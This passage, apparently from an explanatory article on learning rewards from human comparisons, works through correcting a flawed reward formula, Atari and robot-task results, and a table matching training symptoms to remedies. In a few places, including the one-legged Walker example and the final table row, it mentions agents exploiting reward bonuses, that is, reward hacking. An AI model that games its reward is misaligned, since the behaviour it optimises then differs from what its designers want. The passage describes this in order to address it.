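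For the simulated Walker that earned the top score on one leg, suppose the formula gives a one-legged clip 30 points and a two-legged clip 29, but the labeller prefers the two-legged one. The formula alone gives that choice a probability of 1 / (1 + e) = 0.27. A correction that takes 2 points off the one-legged clip raises the probability to 0.73. A clip of the robot lying on the floor might earn 2 points, so the formula already ranks it last and nobody needs to label it. A reward model trained from scratch would have to learn that ranking from comparisons too.

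In this example, penalizing the one-legged gait is probably safer than rewarding the two-legged one, because the agent could learn to exploit any new bonus. The approach helps less when the formula is wrong about most behaviour, since the labels then have to cancel out the formula before the agent can learn anything from them.

### What has worked on Atari, and with people

Only demonstrations have been tested thoroughly on Atari. Ibarz and colleagues tried early versions of some of the other ideas there. A semi-supervised technique, which learns from unlabelled data as SURF does, hardly reduced the number of labels needed and made training less stable. Starting the reward model from a network trained on photographs helped slightly in a few games.

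The newer methods may do better, but Atari lacks the dense rewards and the exact position and speed inputs that help them on most robot tasks. Dense rewards make ties rare. REED worked with camera images on several tasks, but neither it nor PEBBLE learned Cheetah or Sweep Into from images. Successive Atari screens are also nearly identical, and REED's distillation version collapsed on robot arms under that condition.

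Evidence from tests with people is even scarcer. The R4 researchers cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024 in which fewer than half of the proposed algorithms were tested with people other than their authors. Human labels differ from simulated ones, so a method that halves the number of simulated labels needed may save more or less than half of a person's time.

The savings are also largest on tasks where labeling already took little time. Cutting a Walker run from 500 comparisons to 50 saves 36 minutes. On Sweep Into, where PEBBLE's budgets were tens of thousands of comparisons, REED and SURF helped, but with 10,000 comparisons they still reached less than half of SAC's return.

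The table matches each symptom to the remedy with the best claim to address it:

| Symptom | Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never scores, and most answers are ties | Demonstrations, with automatic labels if the demonstrator plays well | Nine Atari games, mostly simulated labels |
| The agent has overtaken the demonstrator | Phase out imitation and drop the automatic labels | Atari, simulated labels |
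| Labelled clips no longer resemble what the agent does | Pairs from recent play (QPA) | Robot tasks, simulated labels, mixed results |
| Clips show little movement or look alike | Pairs with distinct movement (SENIOR) | Six robot-arm tasks, simulated labels |
| Questions chosen as uncertain keep turning out to be ties | Bayesian selection | A test function and a language model, no people |
| Few labels but plenty of unlabelled play | REED, or SURF | Robot tasks, simulated labels |
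| Both clips in most pairs are bad | Ratings (R4) | Six robot tasks with simulated labels; eight people on two others |
| Nobody is available to label | A machine labeller, checked against a person | Simulated walking robots |
| A reward formula exists but has a known flaw | Comparisons that correct it | Tasks known for reward hacking |
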